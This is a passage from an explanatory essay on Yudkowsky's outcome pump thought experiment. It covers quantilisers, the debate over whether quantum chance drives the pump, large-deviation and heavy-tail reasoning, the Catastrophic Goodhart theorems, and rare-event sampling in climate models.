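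Taylor proved a limit on the damage. Suppose that each action has some cost that the utility function leaves out, and that this cost is never negative. The quantiliser drops most actions and makes each of the others 1/q times as likely as before. Since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the expected cost can't rise by more than that factor either:

expected cost with the quantiliser ≤ expected cost under the base distribution / q

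A 0.1-quantiliser therefore does at most 10 times as much harm on average as sampling actions from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser does at most 100 times as much.

This is the bound on the pump with q in place of Z. A strict wish with a prior probability of 10% makes the pump a 0.1-quantiliser, except that it draws whole outcomes instead of actions. The pump's bound extends to harms of different severity in the same way. If every outcome has a non-negative amount of harm, the pump can raise the expected harm by at most a factor of 1/Z.

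In practice, a quantiliser differs from the pump in two ways. It has to rank actions before their results are known, while the pump checks the actual result. Its designer can also choose a base distribution they trust, whereas the pump's user has to accept the distribution of what would have happened without the pump.

Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) restates the theorem to spell out its assumptions. He divides the designer's true goal into an explicit reward, which the system can read, and an implicit reward, which the designer forgot to write down. The guarantee assumes that the implicit reward consists only of losses, and that the average loss under the base distribution is at most a known amount k. A 0.1-quantiliser then loses at most 10k on average. Carey justifies the limit k by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some mistakes, but probably not the ones they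 often make themselves.

Under these assumptions, no other rule that departs as far from the base distribution has a better guarantee. If a rule makes one action far more likely than it is under the base distribution, all the hidden loss may lie in that action. A maximiser puts all its probability on one action, so with a continuous range of actions its hidden loss has no limit. A pump with a very steep future function has the same weakness, because it puts nearly all the probability on one outcome.

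Taylor also proved that if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely, a quantiliser gets the highest expected utility that the limit allows. So a pump user who wants their mother to be far away, but won't let any outcome become more than ten times as likely, should make a yes-or-no wish for the furthest tenth of outcomes. No graded wish under the same limit gives a greater average distance. But the user has to know at what distance the furthest tenth begins.

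### Where the guarantee runs out

Carey shows that the guarantee fails if hidden effects can be extremely good as well as extremely bad. The average effect under the base distribution may look harmless only because large benefits offset large losses, and a quantiliser may drop the actions that bring the benefits. Only exact imitation of the base distribution then has a guarantee, which for the pump would mean leaving it switched off.

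The bound limits how much likelier a harm can become, but it doesn't stop the pump from discarding good outcomes. In the burning building, for example, firefighters might put the fire out while the mother is still inside and alive. The user would be delighted, but the wish is for her to be outside, so a strict pump resets time. Suppose that cases like this make up 60 percentage points of the 70% chance that she stays inside. Her chance of surviving is then 85% with the pump off (60% plus the 25% chance of a live rescue) and 83% with it on, so the user would do better not to use it.

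Repeated use is another weakness. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, where a system makes one decision after another. With the pump, the factors multiply. If a user makes ten strict wishes in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a one-in-10-billion chance. A harmful course of events in which all ten come true could become up to 10 billion times as likely, although the user never asked for anything very surprising.

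Nobody has settled how often real tasks meet Carey's conditions. In 2019, he thought the question needed experiments. The LessWrong forum's entry *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### A body outside the building

The bound doesn't help with common harms. In the 20-minute example, the pump triples the chance that firefighters will bring out the mother's body, to one in six, which is too high for the wish to be safe. That outcome counts as a success because the user asked for her to be outside without specifying that she be alive.

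Yudkowsky had thought of this. His parody of a carefully worded wish rules out recovering the mother's body after the fire, and on the user's second attempt she dies falling from a window. Both outcomes are far more ordinary than a gas explosion. People do fall or jump from burning buildings, so a pump that samples could easily produce the fall. Kwa's objection is strong against the explosion but much weaker against these deaths.

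His conclusion about prior probability also needs qualifying. Suppose the fire is further along, and the mother has a 10% chance of leaving the building alive and a 50% chance of leaving it dead. The wish for her to be outside then has a prior probability of 60%. If the pump grants it, she will be dead five times out of six, even though the pump can't make any outcome more than 1.7 times as likely. A high prior probability limits how much harm the pump can add, but it doesn't make a good outcome likely.

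Kwa later made a similar point about quantilisers in *The murderous shortcut* (2024), which considers an AI with a task such as curing cancer, where most of the plans that would meet the specification are unsafe. A quantiliser isn't enough to make such a task safe, because a plan chosen at random from the successful ones will probably be harmful. Likewise, whether the mother survives depends on the share of her possible ways out of the building that would leave her alive.

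### The assumption about ordinary fires

The bound follows from the reset formula alone, so it holds for any baseline distribution. If the wish was fairly likely to come true anyway, and the future function isn't extremely steep, an explosion that was very unlikely beforehand remains very unlikely. This refutes the claim that the pump will produce a bizarre and harmful outcome whatever the wish.

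Kwa's prediction of a live rescue also assumes that the pump's baseline resembles the record of ordinary fires. That record covers many buildings, some next door to a fire station, whereas the pump restarts one fire from one moment. At that moment, the nearest fire engine may be 2 minutes away or 40, and a gas pipe may already be leaking. If the engine is 40 minutes away, it might not arrive within 20 minutes in even one run in a billion, however often firefighters arrive in time elsewhere. One reply to Kwa held that the essay was about a malicious genie all along, but the more serious dispute was over this assumption and whether chance events in the last few minutes could affect a rescue as easily as they could set off an explosion.

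## Which probabilities does the pump draw on?

The pump can only use chances that exist in the world when the user presses Enter, and these may differ a lot from what the user expects. If physics is deterministic, the state of the world at one moment settles everything that follows. Rewinding time to exactly the same starting state would therefore make the same events happen again, fail the test and trigger another reset, forever. A graded wish wouldn't help, because the spinner used to decide whether to accept a failure would land on the same number every time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum and argued against Kwa in the comments, concluded that the pump is impossible in a classical universe and must rely on quantum uncertainty.

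A slightly inaccurate rewind would also let the outcome vary between resets. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) calculates that an error of one Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres, far below anything measurable) in a billiard ball's position makes its direction completely uncertain after about 16 collisions. Molecules in ordinary air collide 16 times in less than the blink of an eye. But Yudkowsky doesn't mention errors in the pump's resets, so most of the argument has been about quantum chance.

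### What the user believes

Suppose again that someone flips a coin before switching the pump on, and that the coin is hidden under a cup. The user can reasonably give heads a probability of 1/2. But if the coin landed tails, every run begins with tails, and the pump can succeed only if something disturbs the coin.

A fire engine's position is like the covered coin. Suppose, with invented figures, that the user thinks the nearest engine is equally likely to be 2 or 40 minutes away. Firefighters have a 50% chance of bringing the mother out within 20 minutes if the engine is near, and no chance if it is far. Either way, there is a 1% chance that she jumps from a window, and otherwise she stays inside. The user makes a strict wish for her to be outside after 20 minutes.

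| | Firefighters bring her out | She jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Pump on, engine near | 98% | 2% |
| Pump on, engine far | 0% | 100% |
| Average of the two cases | 49% | 51% |
| User's beliefs conditioned on success | 96% | 4% |

The last two rows differ because the pump divides by a different Z in each case. Write B(s) for the user's belief that the starting situation is s, and Z(s) for the chance that a run from s ends without a reset. A pump that always restarts from the true situation gives outcome x an expected probability of

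Σ B(s) P(x|s) a(x) / Z(s)

where P(x|s) is the baseline probability of x starting from s. Conditioning the user's beliefs gives

Σ B(s) P(x|s) a(x) / Σ B(s) Z(s)

The second formula shifts belief towards situations in which success was easy, while the first doesn't, because resetting can't move the engine. Someone who conditioned on the record of ordinary fires would expect a jump one time in 26, but would see one about half the time.

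Habryka made this objection to Kwa's base rates (without the arithmetic), and Kwa accepted part of it. He agreed that the user's own probabilities are the wrong ones, and said he had always assumed the pump sampled from quantum chances. He thought his argument still worked unless physics made the mother's death almost certain from that point on, or the building already had a significant chance of exploding.

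### A pump that destroys branches

Another commenter also read the baseline as quantum, but used the many-worlds interpretation. On this view, every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe, and each branch has a weight that acts as a probability. The commenter pointed out that a device could then produce the pump's effect without time travel. Sensors watch the scene, an AI judges whether the wish has come true, and a small quantum noise generator handles graded wishes. If the AI judges that the wish has not come true, the device sets off a bomb that destroys the world in that branch, so the only survivors are in branches where the wish succeeded.

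The commenter chose vacuum decay as the bomb. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and if a patch of it dropped to a lower one, the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Physicists don't know whether our vacuum can do this, and the commenter would accept any other instant catastrophe instead.

The branch-destroying pump gives the same relative odds as resetting from a single starting point, but can give different odds across several. Suppose earlier quantum events had left the engine near in half the branches and far in the other half. The bomb destroys 49% of the near half and 99% of the far half, so firefighters rescued the mother in 96% of the remaining branches, as in the last row of the table. Resetting keeps trying in the far half until she jumps. The branch-destroying pump therefore comes closer to Kwa's prediction, but it does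 so by killing nearly everyone in the far half.

Unlike the bomb, Yudkowsky's pump was not supposed to kill anyone. Whether the bomb's user should expect to see the wish come true or to die depends on quantum immortality, the disputed idea that people should always expect to find themselves in a branch where they survive. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that supporters of many worlds can reject the idea, but that doing so creates some difficulty for the austere versions of the theory that Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace defend.

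### The smallest push

Habryka thought that quantum chances would favour an explosion over the fire brigade. He argued that physics is so nearly deterministic on a human scale that any visible change to the evening would need an astronomically unlikely set of quantum events. His best approximation was that the pump would move particles the smallest total distance that made the wish come true. He thought a tiny, very local rise in temperature could set off a chemical chain reaction and cause an explosion, while getting the fire brigade there five minutes earlier would take much more movement.

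One reply accepted the approximation but argued that, because brains amplify small changes, it might take less to make the firemen decide to come earlier or to make the mother jump, and less still to corrupt the pump's sensors. Habryka answered that brains are probably redundant, and that changing a decision would mean displacing a lot of matter in the ion channels, the molecular gates that let nerve cells fire. Kwa's side replied that a neuron is still very small next to a hole in a gas pipe, and that nobody could control where the gas went after it leaked, though a basement full of TNT would be different. Habryka said he had in mind something much subtler than a hole, since the pump in effect has perfect control over consequences.

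A little probability shows when his approximation holds. Suppose chance displaces each particle independently, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The probability density of any particular set of displacements is then proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the total distance, calculated by adding up the squares of the displacements and taking the square root. If the nearest arrangement that leads to an explosion is 10σ away and the nearest that leads to a rescue is 11σ away, the first is about 36,000 times as likely as the second. When every way of granting the wish is far outside the normal range of chance, the smallest push wins easily. But if ordinary jitter already produces both results, the distance to the nearest example of each hardly matters. What matters is how much of the jitter leads to each, and that is just the baseline probability again.

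Habryka would be right if chance barely affects the next few minutes, and Kwa would be right if it affects them more. A commenter asked whether the essay's lesson still holds if Habryka is right, since a machine that samples from a "bizarre inhuman distribution" would produce bizarre results however good the wish was. The reply was that physics is such a distribution. This is only partly true, because people learned what usually happens at fires by observing the physical world, so the ordinary results of physics can't be very alien to them. The results become bizarre when the wish excludes the ordinary ones.

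### The aliens who happen to arrive

A later commenter thought the quantum reading didn't fit the story. Yudkowsky says that a powerful enough pump might have aliens "coincidentally showing up in the neighborhood" to rescue the mother. Their arrival would surprise the user, but they might have set out a thousand years earlier, and a pump that rewinds a few minutes can't change that. The baseline can't be what the user actually expects either, because the user never thought of the gas main. The commenter concluded that the pump is magic and samples from what the user ought to expect, given everything they have observed.

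This reading would restore Kwa's base rates. A user who doesn't know where the fire engine is ought to treat this fire much like other fires, so the pump would draw from the last row of the table. It also makes the pump a much stranger machine, since its results would depend on what its user knows. A neighbour who knew that the engine was 40 minutes away would have to get different results from the same pump.

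The pump can produce the aliens without magic if it selects among whole histories, including what happened before anyone switched it on, because some of those histories have the aliens leaving home at the right time. Brun and Wilde allowed for something like this when they considered measurements made before a time machine exists. But Yudkowsky mentions the aliens in a parenthesis about a stronger device, and may not have meant them to settle how the pump works.

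### One atom in a box of gas

In January 2024, Kwa posted two questions on LessWrong that came out of his argument with Habryka. The first, *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?*, concerns a one-metre cube containing one mole of argon (about 6 × 10²³ atoms) at room temperature. A forecaster knows the position and velocity of every atom, except that someone has moved one of them by an angstrom, roughly the width of an atom, in an unknown direction. The question is whether the forecaster can tell which half of the box will have more atoms after 20 seconds.

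Kwa thought the forecaster couldn't reach even 51% accuracy. Colliding balls are a textbook example of chaos, and each atom has time for millions of collisions. Habryka thought the forecaster would be right more than 99.999% of the time, because so many atoms should form some large-scale structure that stays predictable.

One answer estimated how fast the error grows from a published simulation, in which small errors multiplied by a factor of at least e (about 2.7) in the time an average particle takes to cross the box. At room temperature, that crossing takes about 1/400 of a second. At that rate, an error of one angstrom would grow to a metre in about a tenth of a second, and over 20 seconds an error would grow by a factor of e⁸⁰⁰⁰ if the size of the box didn't limit it.

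That seems to settle the matter for Kwa, but other commenters pointed out that sound waves and vortices can last for seconds in real gases. The person who made the estimate conceded that it probably extrapolated too far from a simulation of a few hundred atoms. In ordinary air, a molecule collides about 200 billion times in 20 seconds and nobody could predict its path, yet it typically ends up only about 3 centimetres from where it started.

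Some patterns in Kwa's box would outlast the 20 seconds. If the left half starts with slightly more atoms but is also slightly cooler, the pressure is equal on both sides, and no sound wave evens out the difference. Heat has to diffuse across the box, which takes about L²/(π²D) seconds, where L is the box's length and D is the gas's thermal diffusivity. For argon this thin, D is roughly 0.0009 square metres per second, so this takes about two minutes. On this estimate, both Kwa and Habryka were wrong about the box. A forecaster who knew the starting pattern should beat 51%, but could not reach 99.999%, because unpredictable collisions keep adding small differences.

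### Billiards, water and coins

In the gas box, someone introduces the initial error. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, asked how soon quantum uncertainty alone has the same effect. They model a system as a gas of balls with radius r, mass m and average speed v, which travel an average distance l between collisions. The important quantity is the impact parameter, which measures how far off-centre two balls meet.

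Quantum mechanics doesn't allow a ball to have both an exact sideways position and an exact sideways momentum. If a is the spread in its position, the uncertainty in the impact parameter is

Δb = √2 × (a + ħl / 2amv)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A small a makes the second term large and a large a makes the first term large, so Albrecht and Phillips use the value that makes the total as small as possible. Each collision then multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 2l/r, because a small change in where round objects touch becomes a larger change in where they go next. When the uncertainty reaches r, it is no longer settled which ball takes part in the next collision. The number of collisions this takes is

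n = −log(Δb/r) / log(1 + 2l/r)

| System | Smallest initial uncertainty | Collisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ m | −0.3 |
| Water at body temperature | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ m | 0.6 |
| Billiards | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ m | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m | 25 |

A result below one means that the formula has broken down, because quantum uncertainty dominates before the first collision. Even billiard balls need only eight collisions for quantum uncertainty to dominate, although their initial uncertainty is much smaller than an atomic nucleus. *Collapses and Avoiding Wave Function Spreading* (2014) finds the same exponential growth for colliding discs. Once the error exceeds a disc's diameter, discs start to miss other discs they would have hit.

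Albrecht and Phillips argue that every probability people use successfully in practice comes from quantum fluctuations like these. They trace the randomness of a coin flip to the nervous system, where the timing of a signal varies by about a millisecond, probably because water molecules jostle the ion channels. In their example, a hand moving at 5 metres per second flicks a coin one centimetre wide, adding another 5 metres per second. Variation in the timing of the throw and catch changes the flight time by about 0.7 milliseconds. At the spin rate they calculate, that is about half a turn, enough to swap heads and tails.

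The estimate is generous because its coin spins more than 600 times a second, whereas a hand-tossed coin usually makes a few dozen turns a second. At 40 turns a second, the same variation in timing would change the result by only about 3% of a turn. Albrecht and Phillips admit that they left out significant factors and offer the calculation only as a plausibility argument. Some of those factors, such as variation in how hard the thumb pushes, would add uncertainty.

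Albrecht and Phillips also discuss an objection from the physicist Sean Carroll. Someone betting on the millionth digit of π without knowing it can sensibly give each possible digit a probability of 1/10, but there is nothing quantum about π. They reply that the chance lies in how someone picks which digit to bet on. The pump could never make the millionth digit a 7, but if a roulette wheel determined the position, the pump could make the wheel stop at a position where the digit is 7.

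If Albrecht and Phillips are right, Kwa's base rates are estimates of quantum chances. This helps Kwa less than it might seem to, because the pump rewinds only to the moment when the user pressed Enter. Quantum events may well have determined where the fire engine is tonight, but they did so this morning, before that moment.

### An election four years away

Kwa's second question was whether a forecaster in January 2024 who knew everything except the results of future quantum events could be more than 99.9% confident of the winner of the 2028 American presidential election. He thought not. Radioactive decays shift nearby particles by a few nanometres, and he estimated that disturbances to the weather double in size about every four days. At that rate, a one-nanometre disturbance would grow to the size of the Earth in about seven months.

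He also supposed that the forecast margin had a standard deviation of 76 electoral votes, and that true chance accounted for only 10% of the variance. Chance alone then has a standard deviation of 24 votes, and everything else about 72. If the predictable factors favoured one candidate by 72 votes, chance would have to produce a three-standard-deviation swing to reverse the result. The probability of that is about 0.13%, which is already above the threshold, and many elections are closer than this.

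Habryka expected large-scale patterns to survive, including many that human forecasters miss. Another commenter supported him by comparing voters to builders, who still put a plank where it belongs if someone nudges it in the timber pile. A voter's opinions are similarly robust because they rest on years of experience. Small random effects on millions of voters should also mostly cancel out.

The best answers for Kwa relied on events that push many votes the same way. George W. Bush won Florida, and so the 2000 election, by 537 votes. One commenter cited a published estimate that an extra inch of rain lowers turnout by about 0.9% of the voting-age population, and calculated that two extra inches in Okaloosa, a strongly Republican county, would have moved the margin by about 634 votes. Someone objected that this only matters in close elections, and 2028 might not be close. Steve Byrnes allowed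 for that by multiplying two cautious guesses, a 10% chance that the election is close enough to be decided by random-looking events and a 1% chance that rerunning the quantum events would then change the winner. That gives 0.1%, though he thought the true figure was more like 1% to 10%.

The writer Gwern pointed out that people could also add quantum chance on purpose. Suppose $1 billion would guarantee victory for a candidate who otherwise has a 50% chance, and a supporter stakes $1 million on a quantum gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $1 billion. That bet adds 0.05 percentage points to the candidate's chance of winning.

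Kwa has a much stronger case here. The threshold is very low, and four years is a long time for the weather, accidents and illnesses to diverge.

### Five minutes and a day

The user in the burning-building story has only minutes. Kwa conceded that he might be wrong about how much quantum chance can do in five minutes. If it can do very little, he wrote, the pump would have to condition very hard to get any result, and then perhaps the building would explode. Habryka said he couldn't prove that the building would explode. Nobody has measured how often a human event would turn out differently if its last five minutes were rerun.

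The collision estimates give some idea of what could change. Air molecules move randomly from the start, and a fire stirs the air violently, so within minutes chance could plausibly affect where an ember lands or when a weakened beam gives way. It could also affect people who are close to a decision, such as the mother, if she is hesitating between the stairs and the window, or a passer-by wondering whether to go in.

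Other facts, such as the number of floors in the building, would stay the same in practically every run. An engine 40 minutes away can't arrive in five. Like the builders with their plank, a driver who swerves or takes a wrong turn corrects it and keeps going, so an engine that is already four minutes away will arrive in about four minutes in nearly all the runs. Habryka was right that the pump can't easily summon a distant fire brigade, but it doesn't need to if a brigade is already close.

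An explosion also depends on what has already happened. Gas has to escape and mix with air in the right proportion before it is lit, and in a building that is already on fire, leaking gas will often burn as it comes out. If gas has been collecting in a closed cellar for an hour, a single spark may be enough, and the pump could easily supply one. But the random motion of molecules is very unlikely to burst sound pipes within five minutes. With no engine nearby and no leak, the wish is most likely to come true through the mother running for the stairs or jumping.

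If the user had switched the pump on a day earlier, far more events could have turned out differently, such as who was on shift at the fire station, how heavy the traffic was, or whether anyone left a pan on the stove. A wish for the mother to be 100 metres from the building at eight the next evening would usually come true because she had gone out, and quite possibly there would be no fire.

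## What happens when the wish is very unlikely?

If a wish is unlikely enough, the user will probably get a fault in the pump instead of what they wished for. The pump stops when it accepts an outcome, but it also stops when it breaks, and it can mistakenly accept an outcome in which the wish failed. These faults hardly matter when the wish has a one-in-ten chance, but they can account for almost all the results when the chance is one in a billion.

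### Breakdowns and false reports

Let p be the chance that the wish comes true in any one run, and let e be the chance that the pump breaks during that run. The runs continue until one of these things happens. Their relative odds are the same in every run, so the pump ends up broken in a share of about

e / (e + p)

of cases. Take a wish with p equal to one in a billion. A pump that breaks once in a million runs sounds reliable, but it will break before granting this wish 99.9% of the time.

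Yudkowsky wrote that a wish for something too unlikely ends in "spontaneous mechanical failure". This doesn't need a special rule. A broken pump can't reset time, so histories in which the pump breaks survive the conditioning along with those in which the wish comes true. This also gives a meaning to his remarks about more and less powerful pumps, since a more powerful pump could be one that breaks less often and can therefore reach less probable outcomes.

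A breakdown may be good for the mother, because a pump that simply stops working leaves her with the chances she would have had without it. A breakdown rate of one in a million protects her in the same way as Kwa's reset probability of 0.999999.

Sensor errors follow the same arithmetic. Let f be the chance that the sensors report success in a run when the wish has not come true, and assume that they never miss a real success. Among the runs that the pump accepts, the wish has really come true in a share of about

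p / (p + f)

The table applies both formulas to the one-in-a-billion wish, with one kind of fault at a time.

| Chance of the fault in each run | Pump ends up broken, if it can break | Wish really granted, if the sensors can err |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Screening for rare diseases has the same problem. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test catches every case but wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, only about one in eleven of the people flagged has the disease.

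The pump detects events only through its sensors. Yudkowsky describes it as resetting until it "sees" the coin come up heads, but it stops whenever its sensors signal heads, even if the coin landed tails. The pump therefore conditions on the signal, and the event becomes more likely only to the extent that it is a probable cause of that signal. In the burning building example, the signal is a match between a photograph and a shape some distance away. A neighbour who looks like the mother could produce that match by walking down the street.

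A second sensor would help if the two sensors' errors were independent. Two sensors that each err once in a million runs would err together only once in a trillion, and the wish would really come true 99.9% of the time. But two cameras watching the same neighbour might make the same mistake, and the pump would favour exactly those shared errors.

### The least improbable way

Now suppose the pump and its sensors are perfect, so the wish has to come true. In large-deviation theory, which deals with the probabilities of very rare events, a general principle is that an improbable event tends to happen in the least improbable way it could. The user will therefore usually see the wish come true in that way.

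Dice show how this works. Someone rolls a fair die 100 times and wishes for an average of at least 4.5. The average would normally be about 3.5, and the chance of reaching 4.5 is about 1.5 in a billion, so a strict pump would need more than 600 million attempts on average. In the attempt it accepts, the faces will turn up in roughly these proportions:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
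| Without the wish | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Given an average of 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Each face is about 1.45 times as common as the next lower one. No single roll looks strange, and there are still a few ones and twos. The extra 100 points come from a small bias in every roll.

To see why, let q₁ to q₆ be the proportions of the six faces. The chance that n rolls of a fair die produce those proportions is roughly exp(−nD), where

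D = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / (1/6))

D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, in this case the observed proportions from those of a fair die. It is zero when all six proportions are equal and grows as they become more lopsided. Because n multiplies D in the exponent, even a small increase in D makes a set of proportions much less likely. With 100 rolls, adding 0.1 to D makes it about 22,000 times less likely. Nearly all the successful attempts therefore have proportions close to those that give an average of 4.5 with the smallest D.

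Those proportions, found using calculus, are qᵢ ∝ exp(k × i) with k about 0.371, and D is about 0.178. The same exponential makes a graded wish steeper or gentler. A strict wish about the average of many rolls therefore changes each roll as a fairly gentle graded wish about that roll would.

The loaded die described at the start, which shows six half the time and every other face one time in ten, also averages 4.5. But its D is about 0.294, so 100 rolls of a fair die are roughly 100,000 times less likely to match its proportions than those in the table. Forty sixes in a row followed by 60 ordinary rolls would also average about 4.5, but the odds against the forty sixes are about 10³¹ to one.

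The accepted rolls also barely pass. Their average total is about 452, when 450 would have been enough, because each further point makes a total less likely.

In the mother's case, this sort of improbability would look like a series of small lucky events. The fire engine would catch several green lights, a door that usually sticks would open, and the smoke would drift away from the stairs for a minute. She would get out with little time to spare, and the user might not notice anything odd.

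But the most likely way to fulfil a wish isn't always the gentlest, because several moderately unlikely steps can be extremely unlikely together. Suppose a rescue needs ten independent pieces of luck, each with a one-in-eight chance, so that its total probability is about one in a billion. If an explosion that throws her clear has a probability of one in 100 million, it is ten times as likely as the rescue, and a strict wish will usually produce the explosion.

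### When one huge event does the work

The excess spreads across the die rolls because no roll can exceed six. For quantities with no such limit, how the excess spreads depends on how quickly large values become rare.

If two strangers' heights add up to 4.2 metres, both are probably very tall, but if their fortunes add up to $100 billion, one is probably a billionaire and the other an ordinary person. Height has a light tail, so the chance of exceeding x eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential. Wealth has a heavy tail, so the chance falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, a quantity X is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases.

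If two independent quantities follow a standard bell curve and their sum is 8, an even split of 4 and 4 is about nine million times as likely as 8 and 0. Suppose instead that the two independent quantities are heavy-tailed, and each exceeds x with probability 1/x² (for x of at least 1). The chance that at least one exceeds 100 is then about 1 in 5,000, while the chance that both exceed 50, which would also bring the total above 100, is about 1 in 6 million. An exponential tail is the boundary case, where every split of a given total is equally likely.

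Heavy tails also produce large overshoots. With the 1/x² tail, the values that exceed 100 average 200, whereas the successful dice rolls exceeded their target by less than 1%.

The explosion in Yudkowsky's story is a single huge event of this kind. It would be the expected result if the distance the mother travels is heavy-tailed, so that one long flight is much more likely than a long sequence of small advantages. If the distance instead depends on the sum of many small delays and decisions, the string of modest good luck is more likely. Nobody knows how heavy the tail is for the distances people travel in fires. It can't stay heavy at every distance, because the gas under a building holds limited energy, but it only has to be heavy up to the distance the user asks for.

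Something similar happens in Asimov's thiotimoline stories. The substance, which he introduced in a 1948 spoof scientific paper, dissolves up to 1.12 seconds before anyone adds water. In a 1960 sequel, researchers link 77,000 devices together so that the last sample dissolves up to a day before water reaches the first. They then try to cheat by refusing to add the water after the last sample dissolves, but some accident always adds it. Asimov's narrator notes that several attempts coincided with the real hurricanes Carol, Edna and Diane, and speculates that similar experiments caused Noah's flood.

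The more carefully the experimenters guard the sample against ordinary spills, the larger the event needed to bring water to it, so their precautions make the hurricane more likely. If thiotimoline obeyed the reset formula, though, a faulty instrument that falsely showed the sample dissolving would usually be far more likely than a hurricane.

### Selecting for value plus error

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how heavy tails affect selection on an imperfect measure. They write the measure as V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error, and ask what happens to V as t rises if one keeps only the cases in which V + X is at least t. A high t corresponds to a strict wish. Losing what one wanted by selecting hard on an imperfect measure is called a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

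They prove that the average of V given V + X ≥ t returns to its ordinary, unselected average as t goes to infinity, under these conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. For high x, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed x as one error is.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero.

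The measure can then be as high as the user likes, but V is no better on average than in a case picked at random. An earlier blog post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, gives the technical details.

For example, suppose V follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. In the first version, the error is zero 99.9% of the time, but it exceeds x with probability 1/(1,000x²) for any x of at least 1. In the second, the error follows the same bell curve as V.

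| Required measure t | Chance of passing, rare huge errors | Average true value, rare huge errors | Average true value, bell-curve errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 43 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1 in 660 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1 in 8,900 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1 in 97,000 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 50 |

Up to a threshold of about 3, the measure with rare errors is the better of the two because it is almost always exactly right. Above that, an outcome is more likely to pass because of a huge error than because its true value is high, and the benefit of selecting disappears. Tests on modest wishes alone would therefore make this measure look reliable.

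The proof depends on how slowly a heavy tail falls off. If the threshold t is 100 and the true value V is 0, the error has to reach 100. If V is 1, the error only has to reach 99. With the heavy-tailed error, reaching 99 is just 2% more likely than reaching 100, so the selection hardly favours a higher true value. With bell-curve errors, reaching 99 is about 10⁴³ times as likely as reaching 100, so the selection strongly favours it.

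Kwa and colleagues prove a second theorem for light-tailed errors. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, and V is independent of X and has a finite average but no upper limit, then the average of V among the selected outcomes rises without limit as t increases. An unlikely wish on an imperfect measure can therefore work very well if large errors are even rarer. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a plainer explanation of the same results, describes selection with light tails as a compromise between value and error, whereas with heavy tails nearly all of the measure comes from one or the other.

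If the measure is the pump's reading of the mother's distance, V is her real distance and X is the sensor error. If the sensor occasionally makes wild errors, requiring an enormous reading will most likely produce one of them. In that case, what happens to the mother will be much the same as it would have been without the pump.

That is useless, but it isn't the disaster in the story, because selecting for a high measure can't make the true value worse than the baseline as long as V and X are independent. For the user's actual wish, they aren't independent. The user values the mother's safety, and the blast that gives her a high score on distance also kills her. A commenter on the blog post thought that independence was implausible for most purposes, since a measure usually fails in particular circumstances where it no longer matches the goal.

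Light tails also don't guarantee a high V if the error depends on V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V follows the standard bell curve. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is always zero otherwise. The error averages zero for every value of V, so the measure has no bias. But a score of 10 is most likely to come from a mediocre V and a large error, and even very hard selection never raises the average of V above about 1.

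### Heatwaves on demand

Climate scientists often need examples of events that are too rare to wait for. A heatwave that comes once in 10,000 years might never appear in the weather records, and a detailed climate model is too slow to run until one turns up. With plain sampling, nearly all runs miss the event. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) tested plain sampling with a fast imitation of a climate model, and only 2 of 16 batches contained an example of the most extreme hot and dry event.

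Rare-event algorithms save time by selecting before the end. They pause many simulations at intervals, copy the ones heading towards the event, and drop the others. The rescue that needs ten pieces of luck, each with a one-in-eight chance, would take the pump about a billion complete runs. A simulator could start 80 runs, keep the ten or so that get the first piece of luck, make eight copies of each, and continue. After ten rounds, it would have about ten successes using the same amount of computation as 80 complete runs, although many of the successes would share part of their history.

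Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet (2017), in *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models*, were the first to use such an algorithm on a climate model. They ran Plasim, a fairly simple model with about 100,000 variables, in permanent summer and looked for unusually high 90-day average temperatures over Europe. Every eight days, they replaced each simulation with a number of copies that was on average proportional to exp(k × its accumulated temperature anomaly over those eight days). Simulations that received no copies ended there.

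Plasim is deterministic, so two identical copies would have had identical weather from then on, just as a pump that rewound a deterministic world perfectly would get the same outcome every time. Ragone and colleagues therefore changed the surface pressure in each copy by less than one part in 10,000, and their weather diverged.

The surviving histories follow the model's own probabilities multiplied by exp(k × accumulated temperature), which is what a graded wish for heat would produce. Since the scientists know this factor, they can divide it out and calculate how rare each heatwave would normally be. By simulating about 1,000 years, they could estimate the frequency of heatwaves that occur once every one to ten million years. An ordinary 1,000-year run contained one 90-day period at least 2°C warmer than average, while one experiment with the algorithm contained several hundred with a fraction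 of the computing.

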